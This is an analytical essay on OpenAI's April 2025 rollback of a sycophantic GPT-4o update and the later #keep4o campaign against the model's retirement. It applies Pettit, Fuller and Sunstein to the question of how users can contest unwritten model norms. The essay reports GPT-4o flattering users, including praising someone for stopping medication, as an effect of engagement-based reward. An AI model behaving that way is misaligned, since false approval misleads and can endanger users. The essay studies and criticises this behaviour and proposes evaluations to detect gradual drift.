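| Interaction style and response quality | 30.6% |
| User rights and legitimacy | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalized support and shared working history | 11.4% |

Trust and relational continuity appeared in about 15 percent of all the classifiable posts, roughly half of Lai's figure for attachment. The two figures are compatible because Wu counted a bond only when the writer used it as an argument.

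Users also made a specific demand in nearly half of the posts. In 46 percent of those posts, they asked OpenAI to explain its decisions, respond to users or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42 percent in which they asked for access to GPT-4o. They opposed changes to the model's behavior, including the switching, in 21 percent, and sought compensation or another remedy for losses in only about 1 percent.

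To test the reliability of Wu's coding, one person and five models recoded the reasons given in 200 posts, with moderate to substantial agreement on the main categories. Wu has not completed the same tests for demands. The broad mix of motives is believable, but reasons only a point or two apart can't be ranked reliably. Both studies cover only people who used the hashtag, so neither can show what most GPT-4o users wanted.

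### The campaigners' case

For many campaigners the loss was personal. A user with post-traumatic stress and depression, writing on OpenAI's forum in *GPT-4o Is Not Just a Model to Me*, described the model as a sister and their only source of emotional safety. The user asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4o, not to switch models without telling people, and to let users make it their default. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. His account can't show that another model would have failed him.

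Others wrote about work. One told OpenAI that GPT-4o had been a partner in a creative business and that losing it without warning was "a huge blow". People had built routines around the model's quirks, and a replacement that scored higher on benchmarks could still make those routines useless.

In a press release, the #keep4o community argued that GPT-4o was an accessibility tool, a "cognitive prosthetic" that helped people save mental energy and deal with others. By the campaign's own figures, 98 percent of users benefited in this way, and GPT-5.2 met these needs for none of them, but people who joined a campaign to save the model are a poor sample for measuring its benefits. The community also claimed that Lai had established a neurological form of bereavement, although Lai analyzed posts and took no brain measurements. The accessibility argument is more reasonable than the statistics, because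 if a disabled person relies on one model's predictable way of explaining things, a sudden change can take away help that an average user would not miss.

Many campaigners also objected to being managed for their own good. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote, and another compared OpenAI to a tyrannical parent pulling away a plate. Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o* criticizes Altman for talking about delusion and self-destructive use, which many users heard as treating ordinary feelings as an illness. According to Wu, an OpenAI employee posted in November 2025 that he hoped GPT-4o "dies soon" and called it insufficiently aligned. Adults often make risky choices about companions, and most people would resent a company that ended a friendship because other customers had been hurt by theirs. But OpenAI made this companion, and a manufacturer has some responsibility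 for how its product affects the people who like it.

Some users felt that OpenAI had broken its word. In *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't*, a forum user claimed to have been assured in writing in June 2025 that GPT-4o would remain after GPT-5 arrived. That claim rests on one user's account, but Altman's October promise was public, and OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement about three months later.

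### OpenAI's reasons

In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some paying users needed time to move their work and preferred the model's conversational style and warmth. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now choose a "Friendly" style and adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring it would let the company focus on the models most people used.

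A campaigner replied in *When a model feels like a lifeline* that 0.1 percent of 700 million users would be 700,000 people. The percentage is also hard to interpret because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it. That is still a small minority. A company can't run every old model forever, and low use makes retiring one more reasonable, though it doesn't reduce the loss for the people still using it.

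OpenAI gave no safety reason for the retirement in that announcement. According to The Decoder, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had said in internal meetings that they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models. In August 2025, OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" compared with GPT-4o. That month Altman also wrote, in a post quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*, that many people used ChatGPT as a kind of therapist or life coach, and that their attachment to particular models was stronger than to earlier technology.

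Safety was a better argument than low use for removing GPT-4o. If the model was endangering people, OpenAI should have acted even if a tenth of its users had wanted it. If it was safe, the only question was whether so few users justified the cost of running it. By emphasizing low use, the company invited campaigners to argue about numbers and didn't give them the evidence they needed to dispute the danger. OpenAI also let businesses and schools keep GPT-4o for seven more weeks, which slightly weakens the safety argument, although people may be less likely to become attached to a custom GPT built for work.

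### The same company, pressed from both sides

| | Complaint of April 2025 | Keep4o |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Mostly heavy users with an audience, some of whom set out to provoke the model | People who relied on GPT-4o for company, support or work |
| What they asked for | An end to the flattery, and in some cases an explanation | Access to GPT-4o, an explanation of changes, and control over which model answered |
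| How fast OpenAI moved | A new system prompt two days after Altman's first reply, and a full rollback within five days of release | A promise to restore the model one day after removing it, but no reversal in 2026 |
| What reasons it gave | User feedback and other changes that might have combined to cause sycophancy | A mistake in removing the model suddenly; later, low use and better alternatives |
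| What lasted | The April version stayed withdrawn, and OpenAI began measuring sycophancy | About six months of extra access for paying users, and controls for warmth and style |

Both times, OpenAI could satisfy people by switching an older model back on, and it did so quickly. That speed is weak evidence of who was right. In August the company also had a financial reason to hurry, because users were canceling subscriptions (Ticong, 2025, *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*). Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the failure to keep offering GPT-4o in the interim "a miss" (TechBriefly, 2025).

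The April critics could cite a published rule against flattery, but the campaigners had no comparable rule that entitled them to keep a model. They had Altman's promises, which set no end date. He had promised "plenty of notice" without giving a number of days, so OpenAI could give two weeks' notice without breaching any stated minimum.

How long people had used each version also mattered. They had used the withdrawn April version for only a few days, but GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study comparing reactions across languages, argues that attachment makes users resist later changes, so a developer has limited time to control a model's behavior. The retirement in 2026 suggests that developers keep some control after that time. Attachment delayed the removal by half a year and made it more painful, but did not prevent it.

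The campaigning users had used GPT-4o for months, had tried its replacement and gave reasons for wanting the old model back, so their requests were much closer to a considered preference than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is. But that preference was mainly about their own conversations, and it gave OpenAI little reason to make GPT-4o the default for everyone else.

### Was it warmth or sycophancy?

Campaigners could reply that they missed GPT-4o's warmth and had never asked it to be dishonest. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited GPT-4o with "warmth and understanding" that had helped them through anxiety and depression. A model can offer both without false praise, just as a kind friend can still tell you not to quit your job.

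In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested whether newer models' replies were less empathetic than GPT-4o's. They wrote 14 emotional conversations of ten turns each, including ones about a panic attack, a bereavement and a teenager who was self-harming. They ran each conversation five times on each of three models, GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

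| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognizing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The small differences in empathy could easily be chance (p = .115), but the other two changes were statistically significant. In the self-harm scenario, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognizing a crisis in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-5-mini was worse at holding back advice that should come from a professional, averaging 7.64 in the panic scenario compared with GPT-4o's 9.68. Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in how the models handled danger for a loss of empathy.

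That conclusion is too strong. The researchers told every model to "be warm", which may have hidden the difference that users complained about. All the empathy scores were close to the top of the scale, leaving little room for a better model to stand out. The researchers also fixed the users' lines in advance, so the users could not respond to a reply that felt cold. The tests used the API and a small GPT-5 model, while the campaigners had been talking to GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

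The study also can't separate warmth from sycophancy, because its definition of empathy includes validation and it has no score for false agreement. A reply that warmly supported a terrible decision might score well on empathy. Lai's codes have a similar limitation, since feeling understood and having the model take your side can count toward the same theme. Wu's category for interaction style includes empathy and naturalness but doesn't record whether users valued disagreement. One user in Lai's sample complained that GPT-5 ignored emotions and was "even daring to make demands". The first complaint is about warmth, but the second could be about the model starting to push back.

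Kirgis and colleagues found more sycophancy in GPT-4o than in GPT-5 in ChatGPT, so people who asked for the old model back were asking for a more sycophantic one, whether or not that was why they liked it. They may not have known this, since most of the students in Bo and colleagues' experiment failed to notice that one of their chatbots was sycophantic. A campaigner's sincere denial therefore can't settle whether they liked the flattery, and neither can a critic's assumption that everyone who misses GPT-4o did.

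An experiment could provide better evidence. Researchers could ask former GPT-4o users for real questions on which they were probably wrong, then write four replies to each: warm and candid, warm and agreeing, cool and candid, cool and agreeing. If participants chose the warm, candid reply as often as the warm, agreeing one, that would support the campaigners. If they chose agreement even in a cool tone, that would count heavily against the campaigners. The study would need to follow participants for some weeks, because an answer that feels supportive on the first day may look different after they have acted on it.

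### How far selectable personalities settle the dispute

OpenAI's lasting answer to both groups was to let people choose the model's style. This is reasonable because some people find exclamation marks exhausting, others find their absence cold, and no default can suit both. Someone who picks a friendly style has deliberately chosen it for their own conversations only, which is better evidence of consent than a stranger's thumbs-up. OpenAI can also satisfy a minority this way without retraining the model for everyone.

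Many campaigners, however, did not accept a style setting as a substitute. One wrote that without GPT-4o, the companion they called Rui was not Rui. The forum user who cited the June assurance expected GPT-5 to simulate the older model but still lack the same "mind". Even if a model has no mind, a setting called "Friendly" that can copy its tone may not reproduce the habits that a person has spent a year getting used to.

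The April critics object instead that accuracy shouldn't depend on the personality setting. If a café is likely to fail, its founder needs to hear that from the friendly personality as much as from the candid one. Offering "candid" as one option among several may even suggest that the other personalities can be less honest.

Most of this trouble would go away if the settings changed only the style of an answer. OpenAI could test this by giving every personality the same bad business plan, medical worry and one-sided account of a quarrel, then comparing the facts, warnings and verdicts in the answers. The wording should differ, but a risk mentioned under one setting should be mentioned under all. Publishing the results would let users choose a warmer personality without wondering what they were giving up.

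A menu lets users settle questions of taste for themselves, but OpenAI still has to choose the default personality. Many users had stayed with GPT-4o because it was already selected, and many will presumably leave the personality alone for the same reason. Some won't know that the menu exists. OpenAI also has to decide which personalities to offer and when to override a user's choice, as it did with the switching in September 2025.

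## What it takes to contest a norm that nobody wrote down

OpenAI sets ChatGPT's defaults, and users who dislike one can only object and hope the company listens. Political and legal philosophers have worked out what conditions people need to challenge a government, and much of their work applies to the April 2025 complaint about sycophancy. Those conditions also show how much the complaint depended on OpenAI's willingness to cooperate.

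### What philosophers ask of a government

The political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a democracy needs an electoral side, which lets citizens choose who governs, and a "contestatory" side, which lets them challenge what the government does. He points out that few people would call a country without independent courts democratic, however clean its elections. In Pettit's view, citizens may keep objecting after they lose a vote. Democratic Audit's *Taking democracy seriously demands that we identify and address the danger* (2014) contrasts this with the view he attributes to Rousseau, that an outvoted minority should accept the majority's decision and comply.

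On Pettit's theory, a decision is contestable if it meets three conditions. There is a basis for challenge, meaning that the decision-makers act on reasons other people can examine and dispute. There is a channel for objections, which can be as limited as a suggestion box that nobody has to open. And there is a forum that must hear the objection, judge it on its merits and settle on a response.

In *The Morality of Law*, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) approaches the duties of people who make rules through the story of Rex, a king who keeps failing to make law. *Fuller's Ways to Fail to Make Law* (2008) lists eight ways he can fail, two of which apply directly to the April episode. Rex can keep his rules from the people they affect, and the norm of flattery that GPT-4o had learned was unpublished because nobody had written it. His officials can also act in ways that don't match the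 rules he has announced, and the model's behavior didn't match the published rule in the Model Spec. A third failure, changing the rules so often that people can't plan around them, resembles the forum user's complaint that nobody could tell how the model differed from day to day.

In a passage quoted by DBx (2021) on the blog Cafe Hayek, Fuller says that a government must follow its written rules and also respect the "justified expectations" it creates where no announced rule applies. DepthHour1669's friend had such an expectation in April, having relied on ChatGPT for relationship advice when its advice was still good. But the people who later campaigned for GPT-4o could claim a similar expectation about its warmth. Such expectations support a claim to notice and an explanation more clearly than a claim that the model must never change.

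Good rules also need a procedure for applying them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* separates formal principles, such as clarity and publicity, from procedural ones, which concern how institutions like courts apply the rules. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron wants a list of procedural requirements alongside Fuller's eight. He describes lawyers demanding hearings where clients who had lost their liberty could examine the evidence and argue for release. OpenAI had a clear, public rule on flattery in April 2025, but users had no procedure for invoking it and getting a ruling.

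### Where a company is not a state

ChatGPT's users can switch to another chatbot, whereas most people can't easily leave a state that can fine or imprison them. OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Model Spec to justify giving developers wide latitude, saying that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users should lose out to competitors. Competition works best against faults that customers notice and dislike. A chatbot that refuses too much drives people away, but in OpenAI's A/B test, people came back more often to the version it later withdrew. Competition is therefore a poor safeguard against flattery, and may even reward it.

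Fuller's demand that laws be published also needs adjusting. A king has to publish his laws because his subjects must obey them, and it is unfair to punish someone for breaking a secret rule. But most of the Spec consists of instructions to the model. A user can't break the rule against sycophancy and doesn't need to know it to behave well. Publishing the rule lets the user check the product against it, so the Spec is more like a product label than a criminal code. Fuller's other demand, that conduct match the announced rule, applies to a label almost unchanged.

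OpenAI does work that a constitutional state divides among institutions. It writes the Spec, trains the model, investigates breaches and chooses the remedy, and it can amend the Spec at any time. Georgetown Law notes that on April 15, ten days before OpenAI fully deployed the sycophantic update, the company removed "mass manipulation" from the risks it assesses before a release. Critics of the update could therefore no longer rely on that standard. Courts can hear only legal claims against OpenAI, and the company can breach its own Spec without breaking any law.

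The last difference is the hardest to get around because both theories depend on somebody having made a decision. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have decided that GPT-4o should flatter people. Customary law also lacks an author, but people who live under a custom can see how others behave and adjust or resist. Users who clicked thumbs-up could not see anyone else's clicks or the behavior the clicks would produce. People who object to such a norm have to contest the decisions to add the reward signal, give it a particular weight and launch the resulting model.

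Many users asked ChatGPT for personal advice, so it is reasonable to ask how well they could challenge what OpenAI did, even though a company may well owe its customers less than a state owes its citizens.

### Six questions about April 2025

Adjusted for these differences, the conditions become six questions. Could people see the behavior, cite a standard against it, trace it to a decision, reach someone obliged to answer, get a remedy, and check that the remedy worked?

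Users could see the sycophancy in their own chats, and anyone could recognize the worst replies without expertise, but users could not tell how common the behavior was. OpenAI gave them little help, because its release notes had mentioned only subtle changes.

Critics could cite a written standard, although most of the best-known ones didn't. The Spec had a public section on sycophancy, the same term the critics used. OpenAI warned that the public version "may not include every detail" but said it was fully consistent with the behavior OpenAI intended. That assurance made the text more useful to critics, because OpenAI could not easily claim that an unpublished detail permitted flattery.

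Users could only guess at the cause of the flattery until May 2, when OpenAI described its training and its decision to launch the update. By then, they had already won the rollback. OpenAI's account let them trace the release to a decision, but they still can't fully trace the flattery to one.

The answer to the fourth question is no. Altman replied to a user on X within a day of the rollout's start, and Jang took questions on Reddit, but neither had to. If Altman had been traveling that weekend, the same complaint might have waited days for a reply. X and the press served as the forum. *Making democratic contestation possible* argues that contestation can make public policy legitimate only if the forums open to citizens include a general one, and asks what standards the mass media would have to meet to provide it. This kind of forum gave critics an audience in April, but it could not make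 OpenAI produce evidence, and it favored people who already had followers.

Users who complained got a remedy quickly. OpenAI changed the system prompt for everyone and then withdrew the model, which also benefited people who had never complained. But these changes affected only future conversations, so they did not help anyone who had already quit a job or left a partner on the model's advice.

Outsiders could repeat a notorious prompt to see whether ChatGPT's answer had improved, but they had no way to verify OpenAI's larger promises about training and launch decisions.

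The critics in April 2025 therefore had good access to the model's behavior and the standard for judging it, but only partial access to the causes and to means of verification. OpenAI provided the remedy voluntarily, and a company more willing to endure a week of criticism could have refused without breaking any of its own rules.

### Why agreement came easily and settled little

People who disagree about basic principles often have to decide things together. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, says judges do this by reaching "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they accept a result and a narrow reason for it but leave the general theory open. Two people can support the same law protecting endangered species even if one believes humans have duties to nature and the other thinks an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

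Critics of ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 found it tiresome, dishonest or dangerous, and some found it all three. They did not have to settle on one objection to agree that ChatGPT should not congratulate someone for giving up medication and fleeing radio signals in the walls.

It was also reasonable to agree on the worst cases first. In *The Morality of Law*, Fuller argues that we can recognize what is bad without knowing what is perfectly good. If a workmate asks for a hammer, you know not to hand him a rope, even if you don't know what he is building. Users could likewise reject the medication reply without a theory of the ideal chatbot.

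Two of Sunstein's reasons for courts to prefer this kind of agreement help explain how quickly OpenAI rolled back the update in April. Such an agreement lets people with little time act without first resolving large questions. It also makes losing easier to accept, because the losers give up one decision but keep their principles. Altman could call the model annoying and promise a fix without accepting that it was dangerous or that OpenAI had been chasing engagement, and people who liked a warm chatbot did not have to concede that warmth was bad.

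The rollback closely resembles one of Sunstein's examples. The seven members of the United States Sentencing Commission could not agree on how to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved, and they lacked evidence detailed enough to set sentences by deterrence, so they based their guidelines mainly on average past practice. OpenAI also went back to past practice, restoring the March version without deciding how much encouragement was right. Sunstein warns that the commission may have carried over old ignorance or prejudice in this way, and OpenAI likewise carried over whatever flattery the March version already had.

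The difficulty comes with the next case. Sunstein explains that reasoning by analogy needs a low-level principle that says why the first case came out as it did and whether the second is relevantly similar. Suppose a woman tells ChatGPT that she has left her family after years of violence, and it answers that it is proud of her. The earlier user had also reported leaving their family, and ChatGPT had also said it was proud. Whether the second reply is wrong depends on why the first one was:

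| Objection to the medication reply | Principle it suggests | Verdict on the reply to the woman |
|---|---|---|
| It was dangerous | Don't encourage choices likely to harm the user | Acceptable, and perhaps helpful, unless leaving puts her at greater risk |
| It was dishonest | Don't give approval that the facts don't support | Acceptable if her account is accurate, which the model can't check |
| It was tiresome | Don't gush | Poor, since a model has no business being proud of anyone |

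OpenAI could tell from the critics' agreement about the medication that it should stop, but that agreement gave it little help in deciding when ChatGPT should comfort people, praise them or take their side. The critics would now have to argue with each other about those questions.

The Model Spec did not fill the gap, because it represents agreement on an abstract rule rather than on particular cases. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreements on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech, from agreements on particular practices. Almost everyone can accept the rule "Don't be sycophantic" while disagreeing about whether a given reply breaks it. In April, OpenAI and its critics agreed on an abstract rule and on a few terrible examples, but on very little in between.

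Some of that middle ground may never suit a rule. Fuller distinguishes a morality of duty, which sets the minimum for living together, from a morality of aspiration, which concerns excellence. Following Adam Smith, he compares the first to the rules of grammar and the second to advice on writing elegantly, which is necessarily loose. A ban on praising a plan that the model has just rated worst of ten is like a rule of grammar, while finding the right words for someone whose business has failed is closer to elegant writing. OpenAI could publish good and bad examples of such replies, but a critic who disliked one would have trouble proving that it broke a norm.

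### Did the written rule matter?

One conclusion people could draw from the episode is that the written rule against sycophancy made the dispute possible. Steven Adler came close to this view when he cited OpenAI's Model Spec against the company. Georgetown Law also relied on the rule, comparing the text of the sycophancy section with OpenAI's admission that it had not tested for sycophancy. In its own account, OpenAI conceded that the fault was "something the Model Spec explicitly discourages".

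The complaint was well under way before any of them spoke, and Altman agreed with a user who had called the model a yes-man and cited nothing. But the Model Spec's rule against sycophancy had already had some influence inside the company. OpenAI describes its hands-on testers as people who have "internalized the Model Spec", and some of them had said that the model felt off. Afterward, the rule also made it hard for OpenAI to defend the new manner as a matter of style.

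The second conclusion is that the rule did little, since OpenAI released the model despite it. *SpecEval* lends this view some support, though it does not put the point so strongly. OpenAI gave it more support by writing that "stating our goals isn't enough on its own" and that goals need strong evaluations behind them. Fuller would call this a failure of congruence, and *Declaring Law* (2025) notes that he counted consistent administration among the principles a rule must satisfy to be law.

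Someone who values the rule can answer that laws against theft don't prevent every theft, but they still help victims prove they were wronged. This answer works for a short lapse but weakens if the breach lasts, because users can't rely on a rule that nobody applies for a year to predict what they will get. The March version's flattery matters here too, because if GPT-4o had been breaking the rule for months, the critics were citing a text that OpenAI had never really put into effect.

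The third conclusion is that the raters were also a public, and that OpenAI overrode their choice when it withdrew the model. No one quoted in the April coverage argues this outright, but OpenAI acted on a similar idea when it launched the model because test users liked it, and the later campaigners for GPT-4o made a related argument about choice. The conclusion is worth considering because the people in the A/B test were probably more typical of ChatGPT's users than the heavy users who posted on X, and they did not know they had to defend what they liked. A few loud critics changed the product for everyone, and OpenAI never asked the quieter users what they thought.

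Users who rated single responses were not consenting to a norm, so there was no collective choice to override. OpenAI made a similar point when it called user feedback critical to its decisions but wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Pettit's account of the two sides of democracy suggests a second argument, that even if the clicks had been votes, winning a vote does not defeat a challenge based on reasons. The fact that a majority enjoys being told it is right does not show that the statement is true, or that it is safe to say to someone who is ill.

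That second reply works only where the challenge offers such reasons. The third conclusion is right about tone, where the critics had only their own taste to weigh against the raters', and OpenAI should have asked more people before and after the rollback. It is wrong about false and dangerous replies. For those, the first conclusion explains why OpenAI had to describe the update as a failure, and the second explains why users had to point out that failure.

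### A shift too small for a screenshot

The April behavior was easy to contest in one respect, because the replies were absurd enough to share. Georgetown Law reports that experts warn sycophancy could become more skillful and harder to detect. OpenAI expects users to help with subtle faults, writing that where tests fall short, for instance on changes in tone or style, "real-world use helps us spot problems".

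Suppose a chatbot tells 50 percent of the people who submit a mediocre business plan that it "has potential". Each of the next 20 updates raises that share by one percentage point, so the last version tells 70 percent of them the same thing. The wording stays polite and moderate. Nobody at the company intends the change, and each update scores slightly better with users than the version before it.

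A screenshot of an encouraging reply would prove almost nothing, because such a reply is only 1.4 times as likely to come from the last version as from the first (0.7 divided by 0.5). Comparing each update with its predecessor would take more than 30,000 replies from each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a one-percentage-point rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. Comparing the last version with the first would take only about 90 replies from each, assuming that the replies are independent. The shift is therefore easy to detect for anyone who can still query the first version or has kept its answers, but nearly impossible for a user who sees only the current one.

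OpenAI could also miss a gradual decline. If it allowed a launch whenever a new version was no more than two points worse than the last, all 20 updates would pass. A limit measured from a fixed starting point would stop the series after a few steps. This is one reason to ask, as Georgetown Law does, what performance threshold OpenAI uses for deployment.

Finding the shift would not show that it was bad, since the first version might have been too harsh. Users would have no single reply that everybody found appalling, so they could not reach the quick agreement behind the April complaint. Sunstein (1995) argues in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that when people disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific, but here the specific replies all look acceptable. The critics would have to argue about the overall rate of encouragement, which the Spec does not limit.

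It is much easier to object to a published sentence than to an unwritten norm. In the April 2025 Spec, OpenAI stopped allowing the white lies it had permitted in February. Anyone who thinks a white lie can be justified as a small kindness can compare the two editions, quote the change and explain what is wrong with it. The table compares that objection with an objection to the slow shift in tone.

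| Question | Ban on white lies | Slow shift in tone | What would narrow the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people see it? | Yes, by comparing two dated texts | Only with many replies from old and new versions | Results for every version on the same test questions |
| Can they cite a standard? | Yes, the earlier wording and the Spec's stated aims | Barely, since no text sets the right amount of encouragement | A published target or limit |
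| Can they trace it to a decision? | Yes, to the company and a date | No, and perhaps nobody decided it | Release notes and a description of reward signals |
| Must anyone answer? | No | No | A commitment to respond |
| Is there a remedy? | OpenAI can rewrite the sentence | OpenAI can retrain or restore a version, but must choose which | Test results for older versions |
| Can they verify it? | The wording, yes; the model's behavior, only by testing | Only by testing | Access for outside testers |

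A written rule helps most with the first three questions. It doesn't give anyone a right to an answer, and it doesn't show whether the model has changed along with the rule's text.

Release notes would be the easiest form of disclosure. With the fuller notes that OpenAI promised after the rollback, testers would know when to look for a change. But a company can report only the changes it knows about, and in the example it knows of no change in tone. Notes would have been more useful in April, when OpenAI could at least have disclosed that it was adding a reward based on users' clicks.

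Evaluation results would do the most to expose a slow shift. For every version, OpenAI could publish how often the model praises weak plans, changes a fact to suit the user or sides with both people in a quarrel. The questions would need to stay the same across versions. An outside group should keep some of them private, because a company that has seen the questions can train a model to do well on them, even by accident. The tests would also have to run on ChatGPT itself, not only through the API.

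A description of the reward signals would help explain a shift in the model's behavior once someone had found it. OpenAI could list the signals, say when it added each one and say whether thumbs data now counted for more or less than before, without revealing the exact weights, which competitors could copy. Readers couldn't predict the model's behavior from this list, because a signal's effect depends on the starting model and how hard the company trains it. But if praise for weak plans became more common in the month that OpenAI doubled the weight on thumbs data, critics would have a specific decision to question.

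None of this would oblige OpenAI to reply. OpenAI could promise to publish a reasoned answer within, say, 30 days to any challenge that came with repeatable tests and a stated standard. This would fall short of Pettit's forum, because OpenAI would still be judging its own conduct, but someone with 90 saved replies and no followers on X could at least get an answer.
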